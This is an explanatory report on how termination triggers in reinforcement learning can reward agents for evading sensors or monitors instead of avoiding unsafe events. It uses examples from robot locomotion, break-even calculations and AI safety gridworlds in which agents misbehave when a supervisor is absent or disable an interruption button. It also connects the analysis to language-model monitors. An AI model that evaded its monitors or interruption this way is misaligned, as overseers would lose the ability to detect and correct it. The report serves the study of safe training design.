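# Learning to evade termination triggers instead of avoiding the unsafe events they stand for

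## How ending an episode on a sensor or monitor can teach the wrong lesson

Reinforcement learning trains a program, the agent, by letting it act, giving it numerical rewards, and shifting it towards whatever behaviour brought more reward. Training is divided into episodes, each of which takes the agent from a starting state to an end. Designers often cut an episode short when something dangerous seems to have happened. They usually have to rely on a sensor reading or a warning flag because they can't measure the danger directly. Training therefore penalizes the agent for triggering the flag, and the agent may or may not learn to avoid the danger as well.

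### A walking robot and a one-newton threshold

*Hiking in the Wild* (Zhu, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) describes training a simulated Unitree G1, a humanoid robot with 29 controlled joints, to cross stairs, gaps and platforms. The robot's policy, the learned rule by which it chooses actions, is a neural network that takes in body motion, joint positions and depth images and outputs a target position for every joint. At each step, the simulator computes a reward from many terms, including a bonus for matching the commanded speed and a fixed bonus, "Is Alive", for every step that the episode continues.

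The total reward of an episode is its return. Later rewards usually count for less, and Singh, Benallegue and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Bipedal Walking On Planned Footsteps For Humanoid Robots*, define the quantity that training tries to raise as the expected value of a discounted sum:

$$r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots + \gamma^T r_T$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, $T$ is the last step, and the discount factor $\gamma$ is a number above 0 and at most 1.

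A G1 episode ends immediately if the contact force on the torso exceeds 1.0 newton, about the weight of a 100-gram object. This is a trigger, an observable condition that ends the episode. Zhu and colleagues use it "to penalize falls". Falls are worth penalising mostly because they cause damage. That damage is the unsafe event, the harm the designer wants to avoid, whether or not anything detects it. *SafeFall* (2025) lists sensors, actuators and structural parts among the components that falls destroy on full-size humanoids. *Discovering Self-Protective Falling Policy for Humanoid Robot via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that breaking any single component of a commercial robot, such as a knee or wrist, is enough to stop its work and bring a repair bill.

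The trigger can therefore miss real damage or fire when there is none. A robot that lands hard on one wrist may break it with no force on the torso, while a torso that brushes a railing at 2 newtons ends the episode with nothing broken. Zhu and colleagues close part of this gap by also ending episodes when the robot tilts more than 1.0 radian or its body height falls below 0.5 metres, and they report no sign that the G1 exploited what remained. On hardware it walked for four minutes over stairs and flat ground without falling. The case is useful because this kind of trigger is ordinary. Isaac Lab's *Source code for isaaclab.envs.mdp.terminations*, part of a common robot-learning toolkit, includes a ready-made function that ends an episode when a contact force passes a threshold.

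Ending an episode can mean a termination, a truncation or a reset, and the differences matter later in this report. After a termination, the learner, the algorithm that updates the policy, counts future reward as zero. A truncation only ends data collection, and the learner still estimates the reward that would have followed. Time limits are normally truncations, since a robot that was walking well when time ran out did nothing wrong. mjlab's *Terminations*, a documentation page for another robot-learning toolkit, likewise says to estimate future value beyond a truncation but not beyond a failure. A reset returns the simulated robot to a starting state. *CaT* (2024), a method for training legged robots under constraints, separates resets from terminations, so the learner can treat future reward as over while the simulation continues.

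### Why end early, and why on a proxy

The most obvious reason to end an episode when a robot falls is to save computing time, since simulating a robot flailing on its back is not useful. The flailing also produces misleading data. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot that walks perfectly for ten seconds, falls, and thrashes for the rest of the episode, collecting penalties for wasted energy. The learner judges an action by the reward that comes after it, so these penalties lower the estimated value of the good steps. Singh and colleagues compare the problem to class imbalance in supervised learning, where one kind of example far outnumbers the others.

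Designers also end episodes to discourage whatever triggered the ending. In *Quadruped Locomotion on Non-Rigid Terrain using Reinforcement Learning* (2021), a four-legged robot receives a reward of −10 and starts again whenever its base drops too low, it pitches too far, or the wrong part of it touches the ground. *Reactive Stepping for Humanoid Robots using Reinforcement Learning* (2022) includes a termination condition for collisions between an exoskeleton's feet, because a collision can hurt the patient wearing it and damage the machine. The condition is meant to make the policy cautious before it reaches hardware. Ending an episode deters the agent only if the rewards it forgoes are positive.

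*Safe Exploration by Solving Early Terminated MDP* (Sun, Xu and colleagues, 2021) also gives a theoretical case for ending episodes early. It starts from a task with a constraint and builds a second task that ends whenever the agent violates it. The paper proves that if the reward for ending is low enough, the best policy in the second task is also the best policy in the first that satisfies the constraint. The agent doesn't need to learn what to do after a violation, because an ideal policy never commits one. But the proof assumes that the episode ends on the violation the designer cares about. If it ends on a force sensor reading instead, the theorem only guarantees a policy that keeps the reading within its limit, whether or not that policy avoids the unsafe event.

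Designers use the sensor anyway because damage itself is a poor training signal. It is rare in any one step and expensive to produce on purpose. It can also be delayed (a cracked bearing may fail weeks after the fall), and an ordinary rigid-body simulator computes forces but doesn't model cracks. Even a fall has to be inferred. *Guided Reinforcement Learning for Robust Multi-Contact Loco-Manipulation* (2024) explains that the usual sign is a large force on the robot's base, which stops being informative when the task involves leaning on objects. It uses a minimum base height of 0.3 metres instead.

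In *Beyond Reward Hacking*, Bora (2026) defines a proxy as a computable quantity that steers or judges learning in place of a physical target. The proxy diverges when it indicates success while the target is absent. Language-model training has the same structure, though an episode is usually called a "rollout" and a monitor takes the place of the force sensor. The monitor is a program, often itself a model, that scores an agent's outputs, actions or internal activations for misbehaviour. Some designers leave flagged rollouts out of the training update instead of penalising them, a practice known as screening.

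### Three ways to keep a trigger quiet

Crossing the event with the trigger gives four cases.

| | Trigger fires | Trigger stays quiet |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe event happens | Detected event: episode ends, no further reward | Missed event: episode and reward continue |
| No unsafe event | False alarm: episode ends, no further reward | Safe operation: episode and reward continue |

Recall is the share of unsafe events on which the trigger fires, which is the top-left cell divided by the total of the top row. The designer cares whether an event is unsafe (the row), but termination depends only on whether the trigger fires (the column). The agent therefore loses its future reward in both left-hand cells and can keep collecting reward in both right-hand cells.

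An unsafe event can still reduce reward even if it doesn't end the episode. A robot lying on the floor cannot match a commanded speed of 2 metres per second, and the G1's reward also penalizes undesired contacts. How much protection this gives depends on the event. A simulated wrist does not break, so a landing that would have ruined a real one does not reduce the simulated robot's later reward.

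A policy can move out of the left-hand column in three ways. It can avoid the event by walking well enough not to fall, as the designer hoped. It can set off the trigger less often while the event still happens, which is trigger evasion. Or it can give up the task and so avoid situations where it could fall, which is task withdrawal.

An experiment with no termination trigger shows what evasion might look like in a walking robot. Dharna and colleagues recount how Batra and co-workers removed the minimum torso height from a simulated humanoid and searched for gaits as varied as possible. The humanoid immediately fell over and slid along on its hips, with its torso and hands in the air. Going by that description, a contact sensor on the torso would have detected no contact. Because the search rewarded variety, the result shows that such a gait exists and that an optimiser can reach it, but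 not that a termination rule teaches it. Some designers plan for postures of this sort. *S2M-Trek* (2026), on a wheel-legged robot that balances balls on a plate, keeps a height threshold to reject crouched positions that could otherwise collect balancing reward for a while.

Task withdrawal is harder to see in the table, because it lands in the same cell as success. Bora tried to teach a simulated humanoid to lift one leg. A criterion that the robot must not fall was no help, since a robot that keeps both feet on the floor never falls. (The criterion sat in the gate that decides when the exercise gets harder, so this is a parallel case and not a termination.)

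Zhu and colleagues describe something similar: robots trained on random speed commands may spin in place to avoid obstacles. In their tests, policies trained this way succeeded on 23.1% of large boxes and 11.7% of climbs onto platforms, while policies trained on commands pointing towards reachable flat ground succeeded on 100% of both. They attribute the difference to the commands rather than the termination rule. But robots fall at obstacles, so a rule against falling can only make spinning more attractive. Counting falls would miss the problem whichever the cause, so task completion needs to be measured separately.

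### Selection without intent

An agent can learn to evade a sensor even though nothing in the training procedure represents the sensor or a wish to deceive it. Suppose that the torso sensor were the G1's only trigger, and that no other term penalized contact. The policy is partly random during training, so some stumbles end on the chest and some on the forearms. A chest landing ends the episode and stops the reward, but after a forearm landing the episode continues and the "Is Alive" bonus keeps accumulating. Training raises the probability of the actions that came before higher returns, so forearm landings become more common over many updates. The G1's policy does not even receive the torso force as an input, so the trigger affects its training only through where the episodes stop.

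*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018) describes two similar cases, though neither involved a termination rule for safety. Both used evolutionary search, which keeps the variants that score well. In the first, from 1997, Feldt evolved controllers to brake aircraft landing on a carrier, scoring them on low mechanical stress. Near-perfect solutions appeared almost at once, but they applied so much force that the number overflowed and the simulator recorded zero. In the second, an agent playing the Atari game Q\*bert baited an enemy into jumping off the platform with it and scored points for the kill. Because of a bug, the game did not count the agent's death as a lost life, so the agent could repeat the jump until it reached the limit of 100,000 frames.

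Both are examples of reward hacking, which means getting high reward through a flaw in the reward instead of doing the intended task. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) uses its title as the name for the wider pattern of meeting the letter of an objective without achieving the intended outcome. In one example, a simulated hand was trained on human judgements of whether it had grasped an object, and it learned to hover between the object and the camera. Hovering won approval and was easier to stumble upon than grasping, which is enough to explain the behaviour without assuming any intent to deceive, though the paper describes the hand as having "fooled" the evaluator.

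On the same account, evasion should appear only if the learner comes across an undetected variant of the unsafe behaviour during training, and that variant earns more reward than the safe behaviour within reach. If walking properly is easy and earns the most, the policy will probably learn to walk properly. But Krakovna and colleagues warn that a very good algorithm may find an intricate loophole that a poorer one would miss, so a termination rule that worked with one learner may fail with a stronger one.

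### Tampering, and ordinary blind spots

Evasion leaves the stopping mechanism working, whereas tampering changes it, for example by disabling the sensor, editing the threshold, or killing the process that would have ended the episode. Krakovna and colleagues treat the corresponding attack on rewards, reward tampering, as a separate challenge. Their extreme example is a system that takes over its own computer and sets its reward to a high value. The G1 can't tamper in this way because its actions are joint positions, but an agent with access to files and a command line might be able to. The two problems also need different remedies, since protecting the stopping code doesn't prevent a robot from landing on its forearms to avoid triggering a working sensor. A borderline case is the cleaning robot in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), which earns reward for seeing no mess and might close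 its eyes. This counts as evasion if the test is whether the mechanism still works as built.

Every real sensor misses some of the events it is meant to detect, so imperfect recall alone does not show that training has gone wrong. Invented figures, with 1,000 episodes in each case and no false alarms, illustrate the difference between ordinary misses and learned evasion.

| | Falls | Trigger fires | Missed falls | Recall |
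|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 200 | 160 | 40 | 80% |
| After: fewer falls of every kind | 50 | 40 | 10 | 80% |
| After: fewer detectable falls only | 60 | 20 | 40 | 33% |
| After: trigger evasion | 150 | 15 | 135 | 10% |
| After: task withdrawal | 0 | 0 | 0 | undefined |

Someone watching only the trigger would rank withdrawal first and evasion second. Recall is a better guide, but it can also mislead. In the third row it drops from 80% to 33% although the robot has learned nothing bad, because the robot has fewer of the falls that the sensor catches and as many of the others as before. The sign of evasion is a rise in missed falls, here from 40 to 135. The trigger can't count the falls it misses, so the designer needs a separate measurement of the unsafe event that isn't used in training.

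## Calculating what a termination rule rewards

Before training, a designer can estimate much of what an agent will learn from a termination rule. The calculation uses the return that each kind of behaviour would earn and the chance that it would set off the trigger. This can't predict which behaviours the agent will find, but it shows which of them would have the highest expected return.

### What a stop costs

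Termination takes away the reward the agent could still have earned, regardless of how severe the event was. Without discounting, a robot that earns 1 point a step loses 400 points if it has 400 steps left and 5 points if it has 5 left. *Reactive Stepping for Humanoid Robots using Reinforcement Learning* describes termination as capping the return at a fraction of its maximum. This makes the agent cautious, because under random pushes it can only be confident of respecting a limit by staying well away from it. The incentive to avoid termination can outweigh ordinary rewards. The paper's designers wanted their exoskeleton to follow a reference motion closely whenever nothing threatened its balance. According to the paper, rewarding this isn't effective, because the agent earns more by giving up some of that reward to prepare for the next push and so avoid termination.

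These calculations assume that the agent expects positive reward. Suppose instead that every step gives a reward of −1, a common way to get an agent to reach a goal quickly, and that the discount factor is 0.99. An agent that never reaches the goal has a return of −100, while one that sets off the trigger by crashing on its first step has a return of −1. Until the agent learns to reach the goal, it does best by crashing immediately.

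In *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016) proved a general version of this for an idealised agent that knows exactly how its environment works. If rewards are never negative and some other action has positive value, the agent avoids any action that is certain to end its existence. If rewards are always negative, it takes such an action whenever it can. They also showed that, for this agent, ceasing to observe and act is equivalent to entering a state that gives zero reward forever. This zero is easy to overlook because the designer never wrote it into the reward function. Adding a constant to every reward normally leaves the ranking of policies unchanged, but when episodes can end early, it changes the total reward of long episodes more than that of short ones, which can change the ranking.

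Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2023), in *ROSARL*, give an example with four states. The goal lies two steps from the start and an unsafe end state lies one step away. Every step costs 1 point, including the step into the unsafe state. When actions work reliably, the best policy heads for the unsafe state, because that costs 1 point and reaching the goal costs 2. The best policy changes only if entering the unsafe state costs more than 2. For tasks of this type, where the agent must eventually reach some end state, they derive how low the reward for an unsafe ending has to be:

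$$\min\left\{R_{\min},\ (R_{\min}-R_{\max})\,\frac{D}{K}\right\}$$

$R_{\min}$ and $R_{\max}$ are the lowest and highest rewards for a step. $D$ is the longest average time to finish among policies that eventually finish, and $K$ measures how much the choice of policy affects the chance of a safe ending. In the example $D$ is 2 and $K$ is 1, which gives −2. Unreliable actions make $K$ smaller and the necessary penalty larger, and the researchers also found that large penalties slow learning. *Safe Value Functions* (2021) proves a related result for discounted returns, that every optimal policy is safe above some finite penalty. This threshold depends on the rewards, the discount factor and the longest time that failure can take. Both results attach the penalty to the unsafe state itself, so the guarantee doesn't extend to a designer who can only penalise a trigger.

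Making every reward positive fixes the sign problem but causes another if success also ends the episode. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) measured this with agents that learned their rewards from demonstrations. Under positive rewards, the agents failed to learn the tasks, and their episodes always ran to the time limit because finishing would have ended their rewards. Negative rewards worked well where completing the task was the only ending. In a task with several possible endings, agents with negative rewards finished sooner but succeeded less often than agents with neutral rewards. An environment with both a goal and a safety trigger has the same difficulty, so the designer needs to set the reward for each ending explicitly. *Intentionally-underestimated Value Function at Terminal State for Temporal-difference Learning with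 Mis-designed Reward* (2023) instead deliberately underestimates the value of ending the episode, however it ends. The agent may then keep exploring after a success, which the paper accepts because the agent might find a better solution.

The bias can also come from the learning code. *DERAIL* (2020) includes a quick test for it in imitation learners, many of which wrongly assign zero value to end states. In this test, an agent can alternate between two states until time runs out or move to a third that ends the episode. One version gives a reward of +1 on every step and the other gives −1. A learner biased towards long episodes does well on the +1 version and badly on the −1 version, and a learner biased towards short episodes does the reverse.

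### The break-even rule

Assume now that rewards are positive. Let $S$ be the expected return of the best safe policy and $U$ the return of an unsafe policy if the trigger never stops it. Let $C$ be the unsafe policy's average return in episodes where the trigger does fire, and $p$ the chance that it fires in a given episode. The unsafe policy then has an expected return of

$$(1-p)\,U + p\,C = U - p\,(U-C)$$

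Setting this below $S$ and rearranging shows that the safe policy earns more when

$$p > \frac{U-S}{U-C}$$

The numerator is what the agent gains by being unsafe, and the denominator is what it loses when it is stopped. With invented figures of $S=80$, $U=100$ and $C=20$, the fraction is 20/80, so the trigger has to catch the unsafe policy in more than 25% of episodes. At $p=60\%$ the unsafe policy earns 100 − 0.6 × 80 = 52, well below the safe policy's 80, so the rule seems to work by a wide margin.

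Belmonte-Baeza, Cazorla and colleagues (2026) describe the same trade-off in *Learning Safety-Constrained Whole-Body Loco-Manipulation for Lunar Surface Operations*. They trained a simulated four-legged robot with an arm, using a method that cuts off further reward with a probability that depends on how badly the robot exceeds a limit. They write that the best policy will generally keep violating a limit at some rate whenever the extra reward outweighs the expected loss from early termination. They regard the remaining violations as an expected property of the method, not a failure of training.

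The timing of the stop matters as much as its probability. If the unsafe policy collects most of its reward before the trigger fires, $C$ might be 90 instead of 20, and the break-even probability becomes 20/10, or 200%. Even a trigger that fires every time wouldn't deter the agent, because it would still earn more by taking the shortcut and being stopped than by behaving safely. The designer would have to stop the agent earlier or take back some of the reward.

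### Adding an evasive policy

The calculation so far treats $p$ as a property of the sensor, but it also depends on what the policy does. Suppose that a variant of the unsafe behaviour sets off the trigger in only a fraction $q$ of episodes, at a cost of $k$ points in lost speed or extra effort. Its expected return is

$$U - k - q\,(U-C)$$

With $q=10\%$ and $k=5$ this comes to 100 − 5 − 8 = 87. Evasion beats the safe policy by 7 points and the plain unsafe policy by 35, so a rule that favored the safe policy before evasion was an option now rewards the agent for avoiding the sensor.

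Improving the trigger's detection of ordinary unsafe behaviour doesn't discourage evasion. Raising $p$ from 60% to 95% cuts the plain unsafe policy's return from 52 to 24 but leaves the evasive policy's at 87. An agent that already behaves unsafely therefore gains 63 points by evading, up from 35. Recall measured on an untrained or ordinary agent gives $p$, but whether evasion earns a higher return than safe behaviour depends on $q$, which the designer may not learn until the agent has started evading during training.

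An agent can lose far more reward by being stopped than by preventing the stop. In a grid experiment in *Enter the Matrix*, Riedl and Harrison (2017) gave an agent 10 points for each step on a goal square and deducted 1 for each step elsewhere. The trained agent earned 9,967 points in an uninterrupted trial of 1,000 steps, but 5,655 once a simulated human began pressing a stop button that moved it away for a while. The agent also had an action to disable the button, which could recover up to 4,312 points. Each step of the detour would lose it 11 points, so a 20-step detour would lose it only 220. The agent resumes after these interruptions, and disabling the button is tampering rather than evasion, but the incentive has the same form. Riedl and Harrison add that the agent does not need to sense the button if it discovers that, for example, locking a door leads to longer trials.

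They also considered giving the agent extra reward to make up for what it loses while someone is interrupting it. It is hard to work out the right amount and credit it to the right states. Too little leaves the agent with an incentive to avoid interruptions, and too much would give it a reason to seek them.

### What a penalty can and can't fix

An obvious response is to subtract a penalty $P$ whenever the trigger fires. This lowers the evasive policy's expected return by $qP$, so at $q=10\%$ the penalty has to exceed 70 before the safe policy has the higher expected return.

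| Policy | Chance of firing | Return, no penalty | Return, $P=70$ | Return, $P=100$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 0% | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| Plain unsafe | 60% | 52 | 10 | −8 |
| Evasive | 10% | 87 | 80 | 77 |
| Fully evasive | 0% | 95 | 95 | 95 |

The penalty also raises the reward for evading more thoroughly. Each percentage point the agent cuts from $q$ is worth 0.8 points without the penalty and 1.5 points with $P=70$. To restore safety, the designer needs a penalty above 220 if the agent gets $q$ down to 5%, and above 1,420 at 1%. At zero, no penalty has any effect, as the bottom row of the table shows.

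Detecting evasion more reliably avoids this escalation for as long as the agent can't adapt again. With no penalty, evasion becomes the worse option once $q$ rises above 15/80, or 18.75%. A designer who adds a forearm sensor to detect forearm landings is trying to raise $q$.

When $q$ is zero, only narrowing the gap between $S$ and $U-k$ still works. If the designer improves the task or the reward so that the safe policy earns 95 instead of 80, even a fully evasive policy has no advantage over it. Making the unsafe behaviour less rewarding has the same effect, so penalties for undesired contact or lost balance can be useful even when they play no part in termination.

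So far the safe policy has never set off the trigger, but any real sensor gives some false alarms. Suppose the safe policy causes a false alarm in 10% of episodes and earns 20 in those, so its return falls from 80 to 74. The evasive policy also sets off the trigger in 10% of episodes, so a penalty lowers both returns equally and the safe policy always earns less. A robot that stands still never sets off the trigger and collects 60 points in survival bonuses. Evasion therefore earns the most when the penalty is below 270, and standing still earns the most above that. In this example, no penalty makes the safe policy best, and a penalty large enough to eliminate evasion leads to task withdrawal instead.

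These calculations use each return directly. Some language-model training instead scores a rollout relative to others from the same prompt, so the effect of stopping a rollout also depends on the returns of the others.

### The same calculation per step

Many triggers can fire at any step, and then it is easier to work with the chance of termination at each step, $\delta$. A reward $t$ steps ahead reaches the agent only if the episode survives that long, which has probability $(1-\delta)^t$. The learner already multiplies that reward by $\gamma^t$, so a steady termination chance is equivalent to replacing the discount factor $\gamma$ with $\gamma(1-\delta)$. For a reward of 1 on every step, the expected return is

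$$V = \frac{1}{1-\gamma(1-\delta)}$$

With $\gamma=0.99$ this gives 100 when the trigger never fires, about 16.8 when $\delta$ is 0.05, and about 66.9 when it is 0.005. A tenfold cut in the firing rate therefore recovers about 50 of the 83 points that the trigger had taken away. The formula is the same whether the agent achieved the cut by falling less or by falling where the sensor can't detect it. (*CaT*, which scales rewards in this way to train legged robots, also applies $1-\delta$ to the current step's reward. That lowers the last two figures slightly, to 16.0 and 66.6.)

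The formula also gives a break-even rate of pay. If safe behaviour earns 1 point a step with no chance of termination, unsafe behaviour has to earn more than

$$1 + \frac{\gamma\,\delta}{1-\gamma}$$

points a step to be worthwhile. With $\gamma=0.99$ and $\delta=0.05$ the threshold is 5.95, so the agent would need nearly six times the safe rate. After a tenfold cut in $\delta$ it needs about one and a half times. A lower discount factor weakens the deterrent as well, since the agent cares less about the future it stands to lose: at $\gamma=0.9$ and $\delta=0.05$ the threshold is only 1.45. Two teams using the same trigger with different discount factors may therefore see quite different behaviour.

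Multiplying each step's reward by $1-\delta$ also creates a sign problem, because it shrinks negative rewards along with positive ones. Suppose a step earns 1 point for the task and loses 3 for heavy power use, for a total of −2. If the same movement breaks a limit and $\delta$ is 0.5, the total becomes −1, so the violation increases the step's reward. Belmonte-Baeza and colleagues point out that this weakens penalties exactly when violations occur, and removes them entirely when termination is certain. They rewrote every penalty term as a bounded, non-negative reward, for example by rewarding low power use instead of penalizing high power use.

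### The early-terminated MDP

The strongest theoretical argument for using termination to teach agents is the proof by Sun and colleagues introduced earlier. They call the task that ends at a violation the early-terminated Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP is the standard mathematical description of a task as states, actions and rewards. The constraint limits accumulated cost. An agent that exceeds the limit moves to an extra state, stays there, and receives an end reward, $r_e$.

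The proof compares two groups of policies in a deterministic task with a fixed number of steps. A policy that respects the limit never ends early, so it earns the same in both tasks. A policy that breaks the limit earns whatever it collected beforehand, plus $r_e$. If $r_e$ is low enough, every policy that breaks the limit earns less than the best one that respects it. In the running example, detection is now certain, so the unsafe policy earns $20 + r_e$, and $r_e = 0$ is low enough. If the unsafe policy had collected 90 before the stop, $r_e$ would have to be below −10.

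Sun and colleagues distinguish loose constraints, which the best unconstrained policy already satisfies, from tight ones, which change the best policy. A rule against falling is loose if falling always loses more reward than it gains. When a constraint is loose, $U$ in the break-even rule is no greater than $S$, so the agent gains nothing from evasion, and termination mainly saves time and keeps out useless data. A rule against touching lava is tight if the lava lies between the agent and its goal. A rule against damage that the simulator doesn't model can also be tight, because a policy that ignores the damage may be faster.

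Sun and colleagues tested both cases. In the tight case, an agent had to cross a 16-by-16 maze in 32 steps without entering lava, earning 30 points for each step at the target and losing 0.1 for each step elsewhere. Their method combined early termination with TD3, a widely used learning algorithm, and added a recurrent network that summarises recent experience. It succeeded in 10 of 10 runs on an easy maze and 8 of 10 on a hard one. TD3 without the recurrent network succeeded in 2 of 10 on each, and two methods designed for constraints succeeded in at most 4 of 10 on the easy maze and 1 of 10 on the hard one.

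The end reward in the maze was −10. An agent that wandered for all 32 steps lost only 3.2 points, so walking into lava always scored worse than wandering. With an end reward of −1, an agent that had not yet found the target would have scored higher by stepping into the lava as soon as it could. In further tests, lower end rewards made agents more conservative, so they committed fewer violations but earned less task reward.

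Sun and colleagues ended each episode at the first violation, even on simulated navigation tasks that allowed some violations, such as 25 per episode. Their method still achieved high reward with few violations compared with the alternatives. For loose constraints, they used three standard walking and hopping robots and removed the survival bonus during training. Both learning algorithms learned to move only when a fall ended the episode.

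These results show that termination can be an effective way to train, but they don't isolate its effect on safety. Sun and colleagues used a recurrent network because ending episodes early restricts the states that an agent visits, and the maze results suggest that the network accounts for much of the success. The approach also scaled poorly in one later test, in which *CaT* applied it to a simulated four-legged robot with more than 60 constraint terms. It earned a reward of 0, while a version that terminates with a graded probability earned 682.9. *CaT* attributes the failure to ending the episode at any violation, which leaves the agent no chance to learn how to recover. Sun and colleagues describe a related failure, in which the only route to the goal crosses a forbidden region once and the budget allows one crossing, but an agent stopped at the border never learns what to do on the other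 side.

The proof also assumes perfect detection, even of behaviours that nobody has yet seen. If a sensor reading replaces the true cost, a fully evasive policy counts as respecting the limit. In the running example, that policy earns 95 and the safe policy earns 80, so the theorem guarantees that an optimal learner will prefer evasion. Lowering $r_e$ can't change this, because a fully evasive policy never receives the end reward.

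### Learning what an observer objects to

A designer may not be able to write down the violation at all. Tennenholtz, Merlis and colleagues (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Terminator*, consider an observer, such as a passenger in a self-driving car, who becomes less patient as bad moments accumulate and eventually stops the ride. Their Termination MDP gives each combination of state and action a cost that the agent can't see. At step $h$ the episode ends with probability

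$$\rho\left(\sum_{t=1}^{h} c_t - b\right), \qquad \rho(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

Here $c_t$ is the hidden cost at step $t$, and $b$ sets the observer's initial tolerance. With $b=5$, the chance of termination at a step is 0.7% when the agent has accumulated no cost, 12% after 3 units, and 50% after 5. The agent receives no reward after the observer stops it.

The agent has to infer the costs from the terminations. It can learn from every step, because the observer's decision not to stop the ride is also evidence about the costs. Tennenholtz and colleagues prove that the error in an action's estimated cost shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of times the agent has tried it. Estimation is hardest when the observer almost never stops the agent or almost always does. The practical version trains three neural networks to predict terminations and uses the lowest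 of their cost estimates. The policy receives the accumulated cost estimate as an input, and the learner uses the predicted chance of survival as its discount factor, much as in the per-step formula above.

The method was tested in a driving game that rewards overtaking. In one version, the hidden rule was to avoid coins, and the simulated observer remembered only the last 30 decisions. The method scored 8.7, compared with 5.3 for a standard learner and 5.9 for one that received a fixed penalty at each termination. Removing the survival discount lowered the method's score to 6.9. For a second version, five people watched recorded driving and marked where they would have stopped it out of "continual discomfort". A model trained on 512 of these terminations then served as the observer. The method scored 8.3, compared with 7.4 for the fixed penalty and 4.9 for the standard learner, though the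 first two scores overlap given the variation between runs. Also penalizing the agent for estimated costs at every step raised the method's score to 11.8 in this version but lowered it to 6.0 in the coin version. Inferring costs can clearly beat a fixed penalty, but the best way to use the estimates seems to depend on the task.

This model makes a weaker assumption about detection than the early-terminated MDP, because it allows the observer to react late and at random. It still assumes that the observer's costs are fixed and capture what matters. If passengers can't see a car following too closely behind them, its hidden cost is zero, however dangerous it is, and the agent correctly learns that the observer doesn't object. More accurate cost estimates would let the agent identify more precisely which risks it can take without being stopped.

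An agent can also exploit the memory limit and the running total to keep the chance of termination low, without hiding any event from the observer. It can space out its violations so that the observer forgets each one before the next. The model also allows negative costs, so good behaviour offsets earlier mistakes. In the example with $b=5$, an agent that has accumulated 3 units of cost could cancel them through pleasant driving and return to a 0.7% chance of termination, even though any harm it did remains.

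Tennenholtz and colleagues correctly argue that avoiding termination and maximising reward are aligned goals, because an agent that survives longer collects more reward. But neither goal refers to the passenger's safety. Their scores measure total reward, which rises both when the agent drives more considerately and when it finds uncomfortable driving that the model of the five supervisors fails to detect. Researchers could help distinguish these two cases by showing the supervisors the trained agent's driving and asking where they would stop it.

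## Testing a termination rule in small environments

A break-even calculation covers only the behaviours the designer has thought of, and a learner may find others or miss the best one. A first test that takes little effort is to run the learner in a small simulated environment, usually a gridworld, where the agent moves one cell at a time on a board. The designer writes every rule, including what counts as an unsafe event, so the program can record every such event, even those a detector misses. The designer can often also calculate the best possible policy exactly, which helps show whether bad behaviour comes from the incentive or from poor learning.

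In *AI Safety Gridworlds*, Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017) built this kind of test into a suite of grids no larger than 10 by 10 cells. The agent receives a reward, typically 50 points for reaching a goal and −1 for each step, with a limit of 100 steps. A second score, the performance function, is hidden from the agent and measures what the designer wants. It covers both the task and safety, so an agent that does nothing can score below one that finishes the task unsafely. A single total may not show whether an agent failed at the task or at safety, so a designer testing a termination rule should also count unsafe events and completed tasks separately.

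Three of the grids are relevant to trigger evasion, although none ends an episode because a detector fired. They test whether an agent behaves differently when watched, disables an interruption, or makes its observations look better than the true state of the grid. Leike and colleagues trained two algorithms on each grid, A2C, which learns from actions its current policy has just taken, and Rainbow, which learns from stored past experience. They trained each algorithm for 1 million steps with 20 random seeds and dropped the worst quarter of the runs because A2C was unstable. They report results mostly as curves, so many of the returns below are calculated from the grids' rules.

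### Crossing while the supervisor is away

In the absent-supervisor grid, a short route to the goal crosses a punishment tile and a long route goes around it. A supervisor is present in half of the episodes, chosen at random, and the agent can see whether the supervisor is there. Crossing the tile lowers the agent's reward by 30 points only if the supervisor is present, but it always lowers the hidden score by 30. *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (Gallego, 2026) reuses the grid and reports the totals. The long route takes 9 steps and has a reward and hidden score of 41, while an unsupervised crossing has a reward of 47 and a hidden score of 17.

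| Policy | Average reward | Average hidden score |
|---|---|---|
| Always take the long route | 41 | 41 |
| Cross only when unsupervised | 44 | 29 |
| Always cross | 32 | 17 |

A2C and Rainbow both learned to cross when the supervisor was absent. The best policy that crosses only when the supervisor is absent earns 3 more points of reward than the safe policy, but its hidden score is 12 points lower.

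This policy works only if the agent can see whether the supervisor is present. Without that information, it would have to either cross in every episode or always take the long route, and the long route would earn more if the supervisor was present in over 20% of episodes. Leike and colleagues suggest randomised inspections for a similar reason. For a robot whose force sensor is always on, postures that the sensor misses provide the same opportunity as the supervisor's absence.

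Another way to keep the agent from learning the difference is to train it only under supervision. Frye and Feige (2019), in *PARENTING*, trained agents on the preferences of a simulated human, who compared pairs of possible actions and always judged them correctly. The agents learned with the supervisor present and then moved to the unsupervised grid. In 100 trials, none stepped on the punishment tile. Four ran into a wall, apparently confused by the change in the grid, and the other 96 still took the best safe route. The punishment was only 10 points here, but a supervised crossing still earned 37, less than the long route's 41. Further training on the unsupervised grid might undo this safe habit, because crossing there earns 6 points more than the long route.

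### The off-switch and the bucket

The off-switch grid has a corridor with an interruption tile. An agent that enters the tile has a 50% chance of freezing there for the rest of the episode, while still losing 1 point per step. A button off the direct path disables the tile. Gallego calculates that the direct route takes 8 steps and scores 42 if the agent isn't interrupted, while the route through the button takes 12 steps and scores 38.

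The button route earns a reward of 38 every time, while the direct route averages −29 because half of the attempts end at −100. The average reward is therefore 67 points higher for the button route. The hidden score is 4 points higher for the direct route because it counts only uninterrupted episodes. A2C learned to press the button, but Rainbow did not.

Orseau and Armstrong had predicted this difference in earlier theoretical work. When an interruption overrides the agent's move, an algorithm like Rainbow can use the override to learn about the forced move without changing its estimate of the move the agent chose. To get this result, Leike and colleagues had to change their code slightly so that Rainbow recorded the move the environment executed instead of the one the agent had proposed.

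A termination offers no such protection, because the learner records the agent's own action as leading to an end with no further reward. Suppose the tile ended the episode at once and cancelled all the step penalties. The direct route would then average 21 points, well below the 38 from pressing the button, so Rainbow would have the same reason as A2C to press it. A designer shouldn't take Rainbow's failure to avoid interruptions as evidence that it wouldn't learn to avoid terminations.

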